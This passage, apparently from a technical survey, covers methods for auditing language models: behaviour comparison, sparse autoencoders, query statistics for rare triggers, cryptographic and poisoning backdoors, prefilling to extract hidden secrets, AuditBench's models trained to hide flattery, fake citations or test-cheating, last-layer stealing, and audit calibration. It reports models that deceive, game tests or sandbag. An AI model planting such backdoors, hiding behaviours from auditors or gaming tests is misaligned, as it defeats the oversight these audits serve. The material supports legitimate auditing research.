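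Across all the experiments, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The language-model method described behavior in more general terms, while the SAE method often pointed to particular words or symbols. Three language models also rated how interesting each hypothesis would be if true. The hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice scored 2.67 out of 5, while the hypothesis that it uses more connecting words such as "as" and "or" when encouraging harmful actions scored 4.33. Such ratings are therefore a poor way for an auditor to decide which findings to read first.

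Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs of models. In the earlier study, the SAE method's advantages were clearest when it compared one model with many others. It used fewer tokens, and the judge confirmed a larger share of its hypotheses. It may still be the better choice for such comparisons. For two models, the language-model method is simpler and does about as well.

### A hidden assumption that both methods missed

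In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues used a version of gemma-2-9b-it fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both correctly reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and sometimes repetitive, but this was only a side effect of the fine-tuning.

The planted behavior did exist. Asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", the model answered as if to a woman. But the 1,000 prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and another language model judged only 57 of them likely to reveal the assumption that the user is a woman. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 from both the fine-tuned model and the original. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference between them. A larger search, which picked the 513 most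 promising prompts out of 19,855, gave the same result.

Nearly all these prompts were orthogonal queries, as in the audit tasks discussed earlier. The answers hardly contained the difference, so a better method of description would not have helped. Questions about clothes, health and relationships might have revealed it, but an auditor would write them only after suspecting something about gender. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption.

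The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothes, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one as assuming a female user. The same model also generated the hypotheses, so a consistent mistake could go undetected at every step.

### Unreliable labels and missing features

A feature's label is a guess about when the feature activates. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs and graded the evidence for such labels. They consider the support weak if the label rests only on selected examples that activate the feature, moderate if it also predicts activation on new texts, and stronger if it holds up against deliberately difficult counterexamples.

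An inactive feature is also poor evidence that a concept is absent. SAEs sometimes learn a specific feature that replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for animals might stay at zero in a text about dogs because a separate dog feature activates instead. An auditor who looked only at the animal feature would conclude that one model never mentions animals.

Some features are missing altogether. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, leaving about 4,000 without one. They suggest this may be because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". Those are the features a safety auditor is most likely to need. For example, an audit for instructions on making weapons could find nothing because the dictionary no longer has a feature for them.

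The retrieval tests in the same paper give some indication of the damage. In a search of a large text collection for sexually explicit passages, the SAE's average precision (a score for ranking the right texts first) was 0.06, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary embedding combined with a language model. For hostile language it was 0.18 compared with 0.46. But the SAE also did badly on questions about programming, with 0.20 compared with 0.76, so the removal of harmful features can't be the whole explanation. The SAE method also detected the model that gave risky financial advice.

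Smaller SAE dictionaries leave out more concepts. The researchers planted Croatian texts full of emojis in a collection and searched for the link between Croatian and emojis using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The search failed with the SAE that had about 16,000 features, probably because none of its labels mentioned Croatian or any Slavic language. A language model that writes its own descriptions isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, although it may miss some harmful content or refuse to describe it.

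It is also hard to tell which SAE is best. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. On two of its measures, scores at some settings fell as an SAE received more training, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Chanin also trained four similar kinds of SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the kinds. Scores for automatically written labels were stable across repeated tests, but he could not check them against a known truth because his synthetic data contained no language. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which SAEs for networks with random weights sometimes received label scores similar to those for trained networks.

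These doubts matter less if the auditor uses each feature only to form a hypothesis, then tests that hypothesis on new answers. A wrong label then mostly wastes time. Testing doesn't help when the SAE lacks a relevant feature, because the auditor never gets a hypothesis to test. Before relying on an SAE for a safety audit, the auditor should check that it can separate a few dozen harmful answers of the suspected kind from harmless ones.

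### Variants that need other kinds of access

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for the kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. This requires grey-box access to both models, because the auditor needs the probability that each model assigns to every word of a given text. An API that returns probabilities only for the model's own replies is not enough.

For each word, BehaviorBox joins a 768-number embedding of the word in its context to the two models' probabilities for it. An SAE trained on these vectors learns features that group similar words on which the models' probabilities differ in similar ways. The auditor keeps the groups where the typical gap in probability is large, and a language model names them. Since the probabilities are part of the input, each pair of models needs its own SAE, and there is no fixed space that all models share.

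On about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and articles, the method found differences that did not show in overall scores. Llama-2-7B-Chat predicted the text much less well than its base model on average but was better on 17 of the 26 groups that separated them, including conversational phrases. Larger models were better at predicting old-fashioned spelling and dialect. Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether such differences appear in text that the models write. For each of eight strings, such as tabs and commas, they predicted which of two models would produce it more often. Six of the predictions were correct in 500 texts from each model.

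Kempf and colleagues tried another grey-box method that looks for points in an answer where the two models disagree strongly about the next token. It mostly found differences in formatting, such as the symbols that mark a heading or an equation. The extra access did not lead to more useful descriptions in this case.

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) gives a language model a table of inputs with two models' outputs and asks it to explain where the models differ, so the method can work with black-box access. The paper tests it only on small classifiers for tabular data, such as decision trees that predict diabetes, so its value for comparing chatbots is unknown.

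Their way of scoring a description may be more widely useful. A second language model receives the description and one classifier's outputs, then predicts the other classifier's outputs. For decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, its predictions were right up to 80% of the time. This rose to as much as 90% when the description also drew on the structure of the trees, which requires white-box access. Copying the first classifier's outputs would be right 75% to 80% of the time, so the 80% figure is less impressive than it looks, and the cases where the classifiers disagree are a better test. In one comparison of logistic regressions with two possible outputs, the model predicted 64% of those cases correctly when given the best descriptions, compared with 50% by chance.

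## What is lost without access to the weights

A model's weights determine everything it does. An auditor who compares average embedded answers has only a small part of that information, because some of it disappears at each of four steps:

$$\text{weights}\to\text{all behavior}\to\text{answers to the chosen queries}\to\text{embeddings}\to\text{averages}.$$

### Four losses in a row

Two networks with different weights can have the same response distribution for every query. Suppose one model learned how to make a nerve agent and was then trained to refuse all questions about it, while another never learned the chemistry. If both refuse in the same words, no query can distinguish them, although a little fine-tuning might bring out the first model's hidden knowledge.

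Without the weights, an auditor sees only the model's answers to the queries they choose, perhaps a few hundred of all those possible. Two methods for describing differences between models missed a planted assumption about the user's gender because so few of their prompts brought it out.

**From answers to embeddings.** An embedding may barely register a negation or a changed number, though an injective map would in principle lose nothing.

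**From distributions to averages.** Two models can have the same average answer even if only one of them answers consistently.

Each step uses only the result of the step before it. If two models $f$ and $f'$ give the same result at step $T$, so that $T(f)=T(f')$, then $S(T(f))=S(T(f'))$ for any later calculation $S$. No later test or classifier can therefore distinguish the two models, even with a larger labelled collection.

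An auditor can recover lost information only by returning to a step before it was lost. An auditor who saved the answers can embed them with another model or, if there are several answers per query, compare their spread instead of their averages. While the model is still online, the auditor can also send it new queries. Examining the weights requires the developer's permission.

An auditor who has the weights can run the model, so they can do everything a black-box auditor can. But nobody can read a chatbot's behavior directly from its billions of weights, so a white-box auditor also needs good inputs and good tools. Experiments are needed to measure how much the weights help in practice.

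### A behavior that one query in 10,000 sets off

Suppose that one query in 10,000 makes a chatbot promote a particular company's products, and that the auditor draws queries at random from the same population. With $p=0.0001$, the chance that $n$ queries all miss the behavior is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a behavior occurs on a fraction $p=10^{-4}$ of queries, an auditor who sends $n$ independent queries misses it with probability about $e^{-pn}$, which is 0.37 for 10,000 queries. To detect the behavior with 95% probability, the auditor needs $e^{-pn}=0.05$, which gives $n\approx3/p$, or about 30,000 queries.

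If a behavior never appears in 10,000 queries, an auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about one in 3,300. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 requests could go undetected, and on a service with ten million requests a day it would occur 1,000 times a day on average.

An automated audit can send 30,000 queries, but some triggers are far rarer than one in 30,000. There are about $2.2\times10^{14}$ case-sensitive passwords of eight letters and digits. If one of them is the trigger, an auditor who tries 1,000 random passwords a second would need about 20,000 years to have a 95% chance of finding it.

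The auditor can also include the trigger in a query and still miss its effect. If the two models' answers to one query in 10,000 are a distance of 1 apart and all their other answers match, the mean-embedding distance between the models is $\sqrt{1/10{,}000}=0.01$. Sampling noise could easily hide a distance that small, so the auditor should also check the largest distances on single queries.

An auditor who guesses the subject correctly needs far fewer questions. If one shopping question in 100 triggers the product promotion, asking 300 shopping questions gives a 95% chance of detecting it.

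### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Queries can reveal a model's failures, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can show that a model never fails, unless the auditor makes additional assumptions. The auditor has to guess which inputs will expose a failure, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a secret trigger).

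A black-box auditor also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. A commercial chatbot may combine a language model with a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If no dangerous answer ever appears, the auditor cannot tell whether the model would give one without the filter. This would matter if someone stole the model or found a way around the filter.

A developer who knows the questions in a black-box test can change the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its decisions is also an unreliable check, because its explanations often do not match the reasoning behind those decisions.

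Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access helps auditors. An auditor can use gradients to see which changes to an input would push the model toward a bad output, and so search step by step instead of trying inputs at random. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that a developer trained the model to hide. They cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safety training.

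Interpretability can help an auditor test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can only collect the model's answers to conservative and liberal users and look for pandering. A white-box auditor can also train a classifier to read the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably cannot adapt its answers to the user's politics. That failure is stronger evidence than finding no pandering in a set of answers, though the classifier may have been too weak to find the information.

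Casper and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. Text consists of separate tokens, so gradients guide a search over prompts less well than a search over the pixels of an image. Some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. The two kinds of attack find different failures, since black-box methods often produce natural sentences while the best gradient methods produce gibberish that no person would think to try. Interpretability tools are still imperfect. The paper also reviews other people's work, so it does not measure how much better the same auditor does with the weights than without them.

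### Backdoors that no efficient querying can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that anyone who supplies a classifier can add a kind of backdoor that no efficient auditor can find through queries, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. For a fee, it tells an applicant how to change a few small details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. An auditor without the key cannot feasibly find an input on which this model and the same model without the check differ, even by querying both. Seeing some altered applications does not help anyone forge a new one.

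This is an existence result. It shows that such backdoors are possible, and gives no evidence that any deployed model has one.

Some backdoors stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such backdoors for two simple types of model. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and manipulates only the procedure's random numbers. It is still unknown whether this is possible with other popular training methods.

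Attackers more often plant backdoors by adding examples with false labels to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that these backdoors cannot have the same protection. If the secret rule for triggers reaches the model only through the labels, the training process has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by repeating the training.

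Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the rule was one that cryptographers believe no efficient program can learn from examples. The proof is little help to an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor, because the defender must already have examples of the trigger, and access to the weights does not provide them.

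### Finding secrets and hidden behaviors

Several recent experiments compare black-box and white-box methods on models with a known secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word such as "gold". Another followed an instruction written in its prompt in Base64, a standard encoding that most people can't read. The third answered questions as if every user had the same gender. The researchers then had a smaller language model guess each secret from the output of one method at a time.

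The most effective black-box method was prefilling. The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In a variant, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time when the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's gender.

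The white-box methods included sparse autoencoders on the model's own activations and the logit lens, which shows what words a middle layer would predict if it were the last. They usually improved the auditor's guesses, but less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations would contain little trace of it. Almost nothing worked well on direct questions about the secret word, although prefilling did better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

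These success rates are higher than an auditor should expect in practice. The guessing model was told what kind of secret to look for. For the gender secret it had only two options, so random guessing would succeed half the time. A real auditor would first have to suspect that the model was making an assumption about gender. Prefilling also requires control over the conversation format, which not every API allows.

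How the test models are trained also affects how well white-box methods appear to work. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This training left an unusually obvious trace in the activations, which made the white-box methods look unrealistically effective on the secret word.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open task in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behavior.

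With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It removes the chat format, so that the model just continues a text, and uses another language model to write many varied openings. Prefilling, also with prompts written by a second model, reached 51.6%. Neither method improved on ordinary chat without the second model, so the variety of the queries seems to have mattered most.

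White-box tools helped with only some of the models. The easiest models to audit had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On these, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

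Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of what it found. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. Some tools also distracted the agent. One white-box tool applies a steering vector for honesty, but the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

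AuditBench shows that five particular white-box tools did worse than good prompting when one agent used them. It did not test gradient-based searches or fine-tuning, which are central to Casper and colleagues' case. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite two results that favor access to the internals. In one, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. In the other, an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than prompting did.

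### Tracing parents and training data

*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) compared methods for identifying a model's parent, the model that someone fine-tuned or compressed to make it. The study used 22 open models with documented parents and up to 19 candidate parents for each.

The white-box method in the comparison, REEF, runs 200 statements through both models and records the activations at one layer. Let $X$ have one row of activations per statement. Then $K=XX^\top$ contains a similarity score for every pair of statements, and $L$ is the same table for the other model. After centering both tables, REEF computes

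$$\frac{\langle K_c,L_c\rangle_F}{\|K_c\|_F\,\|L_c\|_F},$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The score is 1 if the tables have the same pattern. Both tables have 200 rows and columns, so the two models can have different numbers of activations.

BReF, the grey-box method that Zeng and colleagues propose, records the probability a model assigns to each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. It then repeats each question with 13 small edits, such as an extra space, and measures the change $\log p_{\text{edited}}-\log p_{\text{original}}$ for each option. Two models get a high score if the same edits shift their probabilities in the same directions.

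| Method | What it uses | Parent ranked first (of 22) | Parent in the top three (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Text | 5 | 11 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 14 | 15 |
| Agreement on multiple-choice answers | The chosen option | 14 | 16 |
| REEF | Activations | 15 | 21 |
| BReF | Option probabilities | 22 | 22 |

REEF ranked only slightly more parent models first than the best black-box methods did, but it ranked many more in the top three. The comparison is rough because BReF sends each model 13,594 inputs while REEF sends only 200, and because Model Equality Testing and LLMmap were designed for other purposes.

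An auditor can identify fewer parents when an API returns only the answer. In a better-matched comparison, with the same 971 questions and edits, comparing the chosen options identified 14 parents, and comparing the changes in probability identified 19. BReF identified all 22 by using only the 25 questions on which both models reacted most strongly to the edits. That result is somewhat fragile, as it fell to between 18 and 20 when the researchers reordered the answer options.

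In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tried to infer what kind of text a model had been trained on. He trained 36 LoRA adapters for a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and narrative prose. All the adapters answered the same 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. A classifier then predicted each adapter's subject without having seen any other adapter trained on the same dataset. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

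| Features | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | 0.417 | 0.194–0.639 |
| Statistics of the activations | 0.611 | 0.417–0.806 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.417–0.861 |
| Text only | 0.639 | 0.417–0.861 |
| Average embedding only | 0.611 | 0.389–0.833 |

Before the experiment, Rane predicted that the weights would do best and the outputs worst. The results show that text alone can be enough to do clearly better than chance. They do not establish the reverse of the predicted order, because the intervals overlap widely and the gap between outputs and activations comes from a single adapter.

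The weights probably scored low because Rane reduced each adapter to 48 numbers, such as the size of the changes in different layers, and ignored the direction of those changes. The classifier still identified the exact dataset from these numbers in all 36 cases when it had seen another adapter from the same dataset. An auditor who has the weights can also run the model and use the text it produces, so a white-box audit doesn't have to do worse than a black-box one.

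The classifier did nearly as well with the average embedding alone as with all the output features, even though Rane averaged over all 200 prompts. Embedding and averaging therefore lost little of the information the classifier needed in this experiment. But the classifier only had to distinguish broad subjects, which text embeddings preserve well, so the result is weaker evidence about an audit for a hidden instruction or a single false fact.

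### When queries are enough

For a small enough model, an auditor may lose almost nothing by working without the weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted an artificial pattern in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to describe what each network computed.

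With only the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra read networks of 353 weights well but became unreliable at 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it recovered the planted pattern in all 39 runs. In 12 of those, the tool provided only the network's predictions, and the results were as accurate as with the weights.

Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that omitted some deaths of women farmers over 65, so it underestimated the risk for that group. Astra found the group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. On a control network without the bias, Astra raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none in three runs without them.

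A short script found the affected group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. The researchers knew what form the bias took when they wrote the script, while Astra had to design its own search.

The number of possible inputs probably explains most of the difference from language models. The network in the bias audit had 11 inputs, nine of which could take only two values. An auditor could test all 512 combinations of these nine at many ages and many values of the remaining input. The chosen queries would then miss very little of the network's behavior, whereas a chatbot has too many possible inputs to cover in this way.

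Liu and Yang point to another study of small clinical networks, in which a black-box auditor with few queries and no tools did worse than one who read the weights. They conclude that the budget for queries and computation determines the outcome, which is plausible for routine audits of small networks. But repairing a network by editing its weights still requires access to them, and in Liu and Yang's own results, repair was the task on which Astra did worst.

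### What outputs reveal about the weights

Outputs can also reveal some of a model's internal structure. In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector of $h$ hidden numbers by a matrix $W$ to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than $h$. If an auditor collects the logits from many queries as the columns of a matrix $Z$, then

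$$Z=WH,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors. The rank of $Z$ cannot exceed $h$, so with enough varied queries the number of nonzero singular values equals $h$. The auditor can also recover $W$, but only up to an invertible matrix $A$, because $WA$ and $A^{-1}H$ would produce the same logits.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada (hidden size 1,024) and babbage (hidden size 2,048), for under $20. They also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

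*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines the next layer down. If that layer passes its information through a narrow bottleneck, the hidden vectors may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The dimension of that surface then shows how narrow the bottleneck is.

These methods work on logits, so an auditor who receives only text cannot apply them directly. An auditor with grey-box access could use the hidden size to help detect that a provider had substituted a model of a different size, but not to find a hidden instruction or a rare trigger.

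### The access auditors can get

Developers worry that outside auditors with white-box access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors most of the benefits of this access without letting the weights leave the company. A specialized API could let auditors run their own analyses of the activations and gradients and fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The API would need careful design, because some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities, under contracts that penalize leaks.

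Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. The article gives other outside auditors no right of access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. How much these evaluators can find out will depend on whether the companies let them run their own analyses on the weights and fine-tune the models.

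## Checking that an audit result is right

An audit can flag an honest service, miss an altered one, or find a real difference that doesn't matter. It can also work on the models the auditor practised on and fail on others. Each error needs its own check, and an auditor can run several of these checks before querying the suspect service.

### Comparing a model with itself

In same-against-same calibration, the auditor runs the complete audit many times on two sets of answers from the same model and counts the flags, all of which are false alarms.

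Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 of these comparisons for each of five models before relying on log probabilities. Log probabilities shift slightly with the other requests in a batch, so they mixed their 16 test prompts with 48 unrelated ones each time. The values would probably have varied less without the unrelated prompts, and the resulting threshold might have been low enough to flag a busy service that was running the correct model.

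A few comparisons can't show that an audit has a low false-positive rate. Fang and colleagues found no false alarms in 16 comparisons, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%, because a test with that rate would raise no false alarms in 16 comparisons about one time in 20. By the same standard, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 comparisons with no false alarms.

The auditor's own copy also represents only one way of running the model. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on the same processor with six software packages, at temperature zero and one request at a time. One reasoning model solved between 62% and 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, depending on the package. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, within one package, changing only the code that computes attention, one of the network's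 main operations, altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) reports that the variance in benchmark scores between packages was about 70% higher when each used its own default settings than when the settings matched.

An auditor should calibrate the test on many honest ways of running the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses 16 to 19 configurations with different temperatures, precisions, system prompts and repetition penalties. Its test statistic is the number of answers that are very unlikely under the claimed model, after an adjustment for temperature. The auditor simulates honest audits under each configuration, finds the value that the statistic exceeds 5% of the time, and uses the largest of these values as the threshold. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short probe, the false-alarm rate was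 never above 6.9%. If the configurations had not included repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint.

A stricter threshold makes real substitutions harder to detect. When the researchers calibrated Gao's test and the rank-based test the same way, neither ever detected a provider that sent 10% of 200 short requests to another model. API-TAIL detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The company that developed API-TAIL ran this comparison and adapted the older tests itself, so an independent replication would be useful.

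### Planting differences of known size

A test that never flags anything has no false alarms, so the auditor also needs to measure how often the test detects real differences. The usual way is to plant differences in a model and count how many the audit finds.

Planted differences are most informative when they range from small to large. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps or removing from about 0.1% to all of its weights. They then looked for the smallest change at which an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one at least 90% of the time. Gao's test reached 90% only when half the weights were removed, while log-probability tracking reached it when 0.1% were removed.

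A detection rate applies only to the kind of change the auditor planted. All the methods were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, probably because it changes the weights so little. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. An auditor who had planted only changes from ordinary fine-tuning would overestimate the chance of detecting LoRA fine-tuning.

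The same substitute can also be easy or hard to detect depending on who runs it. With default settings and 10% substitution, API-TAIL detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when an outside provider ran it, but never when it ran on the developer's own platform.

### A blinded test on clinical models

Auditors who know where the planted differences are may find them more easily than in a real audit. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) therefore hid the flaws from the auditor, GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. Four kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, each used 25 facts about a patient to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months.

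From each clean model $f$ they made three flawed copies by adding a function $\delta$ to its output:

$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x).$$

The output is in log-odds, so adding 1 turns a risk of 50% into 73%, and subtracting 1 turns it into 27%. One kind of flaw lowered the output by 1 for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. Another reversed a known risk factor, so that older patients, for example, appeared to be at lower risk. The third added a sudden step, such as a jump of 1 above age 69. The 24 flawed and eight clean models received random names, and Liu and Yang fixed the answer key and the judging rules before the first run.

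Astra's only tool was a calculator that could also return a model's predictions. Before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaws. They fixed this leak and saved a record of every call Astra made. Astra made 1,219 calls in the black-box runs and never tried to look inside the tool or the model. A program flagged four calls for inspection, all from the separate runs in which Astra had the weights.

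Astra audited each model three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script written by people who knew the three kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 flawed models.

The false alarms were much worse than expected. Astra reported 1,132 problems, of which a program could check 1,089 against the models' average behavior. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail this check, but 60% did. They then examined the failures again, with criteria they chose after seeing the results:

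| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real, but smaller than the check required | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports described something real but small. Two kinds of model make predictions in steps by design, and Astra reported long lists of these steps. The check counted only effects of at least 0.25 in log-odds, a threshold that suited the planted flaws better than it suited the effects Astra reported.

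A validation needs unaltered models as controls. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on these clean models, so an auditor who flagged a model for any reported problem would have flagged them nearly every time. When a model had a planted flaw, Astra listed it first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But in 11 runs on clean models, the first problem listed was one the model did not have, so a regulator could not tell from such a list alone whether a model had a serious flaw.

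Access to the weights made little difference in the one comparison Liu and Yang ran. Astra wrote a formula to imitate each model. For the two clean neural networks, the formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. These networks had no planted flaws, so the comparison does not show whether the weights help an auditor find one.

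An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about the world. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it found in the clean models, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs.

The 96% detection rate is probably higher than an auditor should expect in practice. The flaws were large. The prompt did not mention that anyone had planted them, but it named the three kinds of problem to report, which an auditor would not be told in a real audit.

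### Testing on unrelated models

A classifier trained on a labelled collection of models should also be tested on less closely related models, because it may work only on models similar to those it learned from. Helm and colleagues split their 100 political and non-political adapters at random 500 times and averaged the errors. That average is precise, but every adapter came from the same base model, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would work on adapters from a different base model.

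Related models share weaknesses. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark, kept questions that had fooled a panel of five models, one of them from Meta. It then rescored Meta's models on only the questions that had qualified without the help of that panel member. Their scores rose by 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the effect persisted when the panel member itself was excluded. The original questions had evidently captured weaknesses that Meta's models share.

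The auditor should therefore hold out whole groups of models. Helm and colleagues held out every model from one family in their study of cached responses, and Rane held out every model trained on one data set.

Grouping answers by model also shows how little independent evidence an audit may have. Suppose a classifier labels 18 of 20 held-out models correctly, using 200 answers from each. The audit has 4,000 answers but only 20 results, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 70% to 97%. More answers from these models would place each one more precisely on the map but would not increase the number of results.

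If the models are related, the interval should be wider still. Liu and Yang use the effective sample size

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of results, $k$ is the number in each group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the 20 models come from four base models and $\rho$ is 0.25, the effective size is 10 and the interval widens to 60%–98%. In the clinical test, the three runs on each model always agreed, so $\rho$ was 1 and the 72 runs counted as 24. This gives an interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate, where 72 independent runs would have given 88% to 99%. Rane's 36 adapters gave similarly wide intervals because they came from only 18 data sets.

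### Repeating the audit with other choices

An audit result may depend on the embedding model, the questions or the classifier. An auditor who has saved the answers can easily change the embedding model or the classifier. Both are worth changing, since the audit missed the hidden instruction entirely with one embedding model. Changing the questions requires new answers.

Gao and colleagues tested 15 of their endpoints with three sets of prompts, and the verdict for three of them depended on the set. Groq's Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, passed with Wikipedia passages and general instructions but failed with coding problems. With the Wikipedia prompts alone, the audit would have flagged eight endpoints instead of 11.

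A flag can be right even when different sets of questions give different results. For example, a change in precision may affect code more than prose, and the auditor can then report that the difference appears on coding problems. It is more worrying if two random halves of the same set give different results, because then the difference is close to the limit of what the test can detect.

The auditor has to name the main analysis in advance and report all the others. Three embedding models, three question sets and three classifiers make 27 analyses. At a significance level of 5%, 27 independent analyses would have a 75% chance of producing at least one false positive. Analyses that share answers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower.

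### When an auditor runs many tests

The same problem arises when one test checks many services. If all 31 endpoints in an audit like Gao's were honest and the false-positive rate were 1%, we would expect $31\times0.01=0.31$ false flags, and the chance of at least one would be $1-0.99^{31}$, or about 27%. At the same rate, hourly tests of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored would raise about 45 false flags a day, which helps explain why they set such a high threshold.

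Gao and colleagues repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half the tests found a difference. If the samples are independent, an endpoint serving the correct model would fail by chance about once in 40 million audits. Repeating the test doesn't protect against systematic errors, however. For example, if the auditor used the wrong chat template, all ten tests could find a difference even though the model is correct.

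The chance that a particular flag is right also depends on how common alterations are. Let $\pi$ be the share of altered endpoints, $\beta$ the power and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\Pr(\text{altered}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

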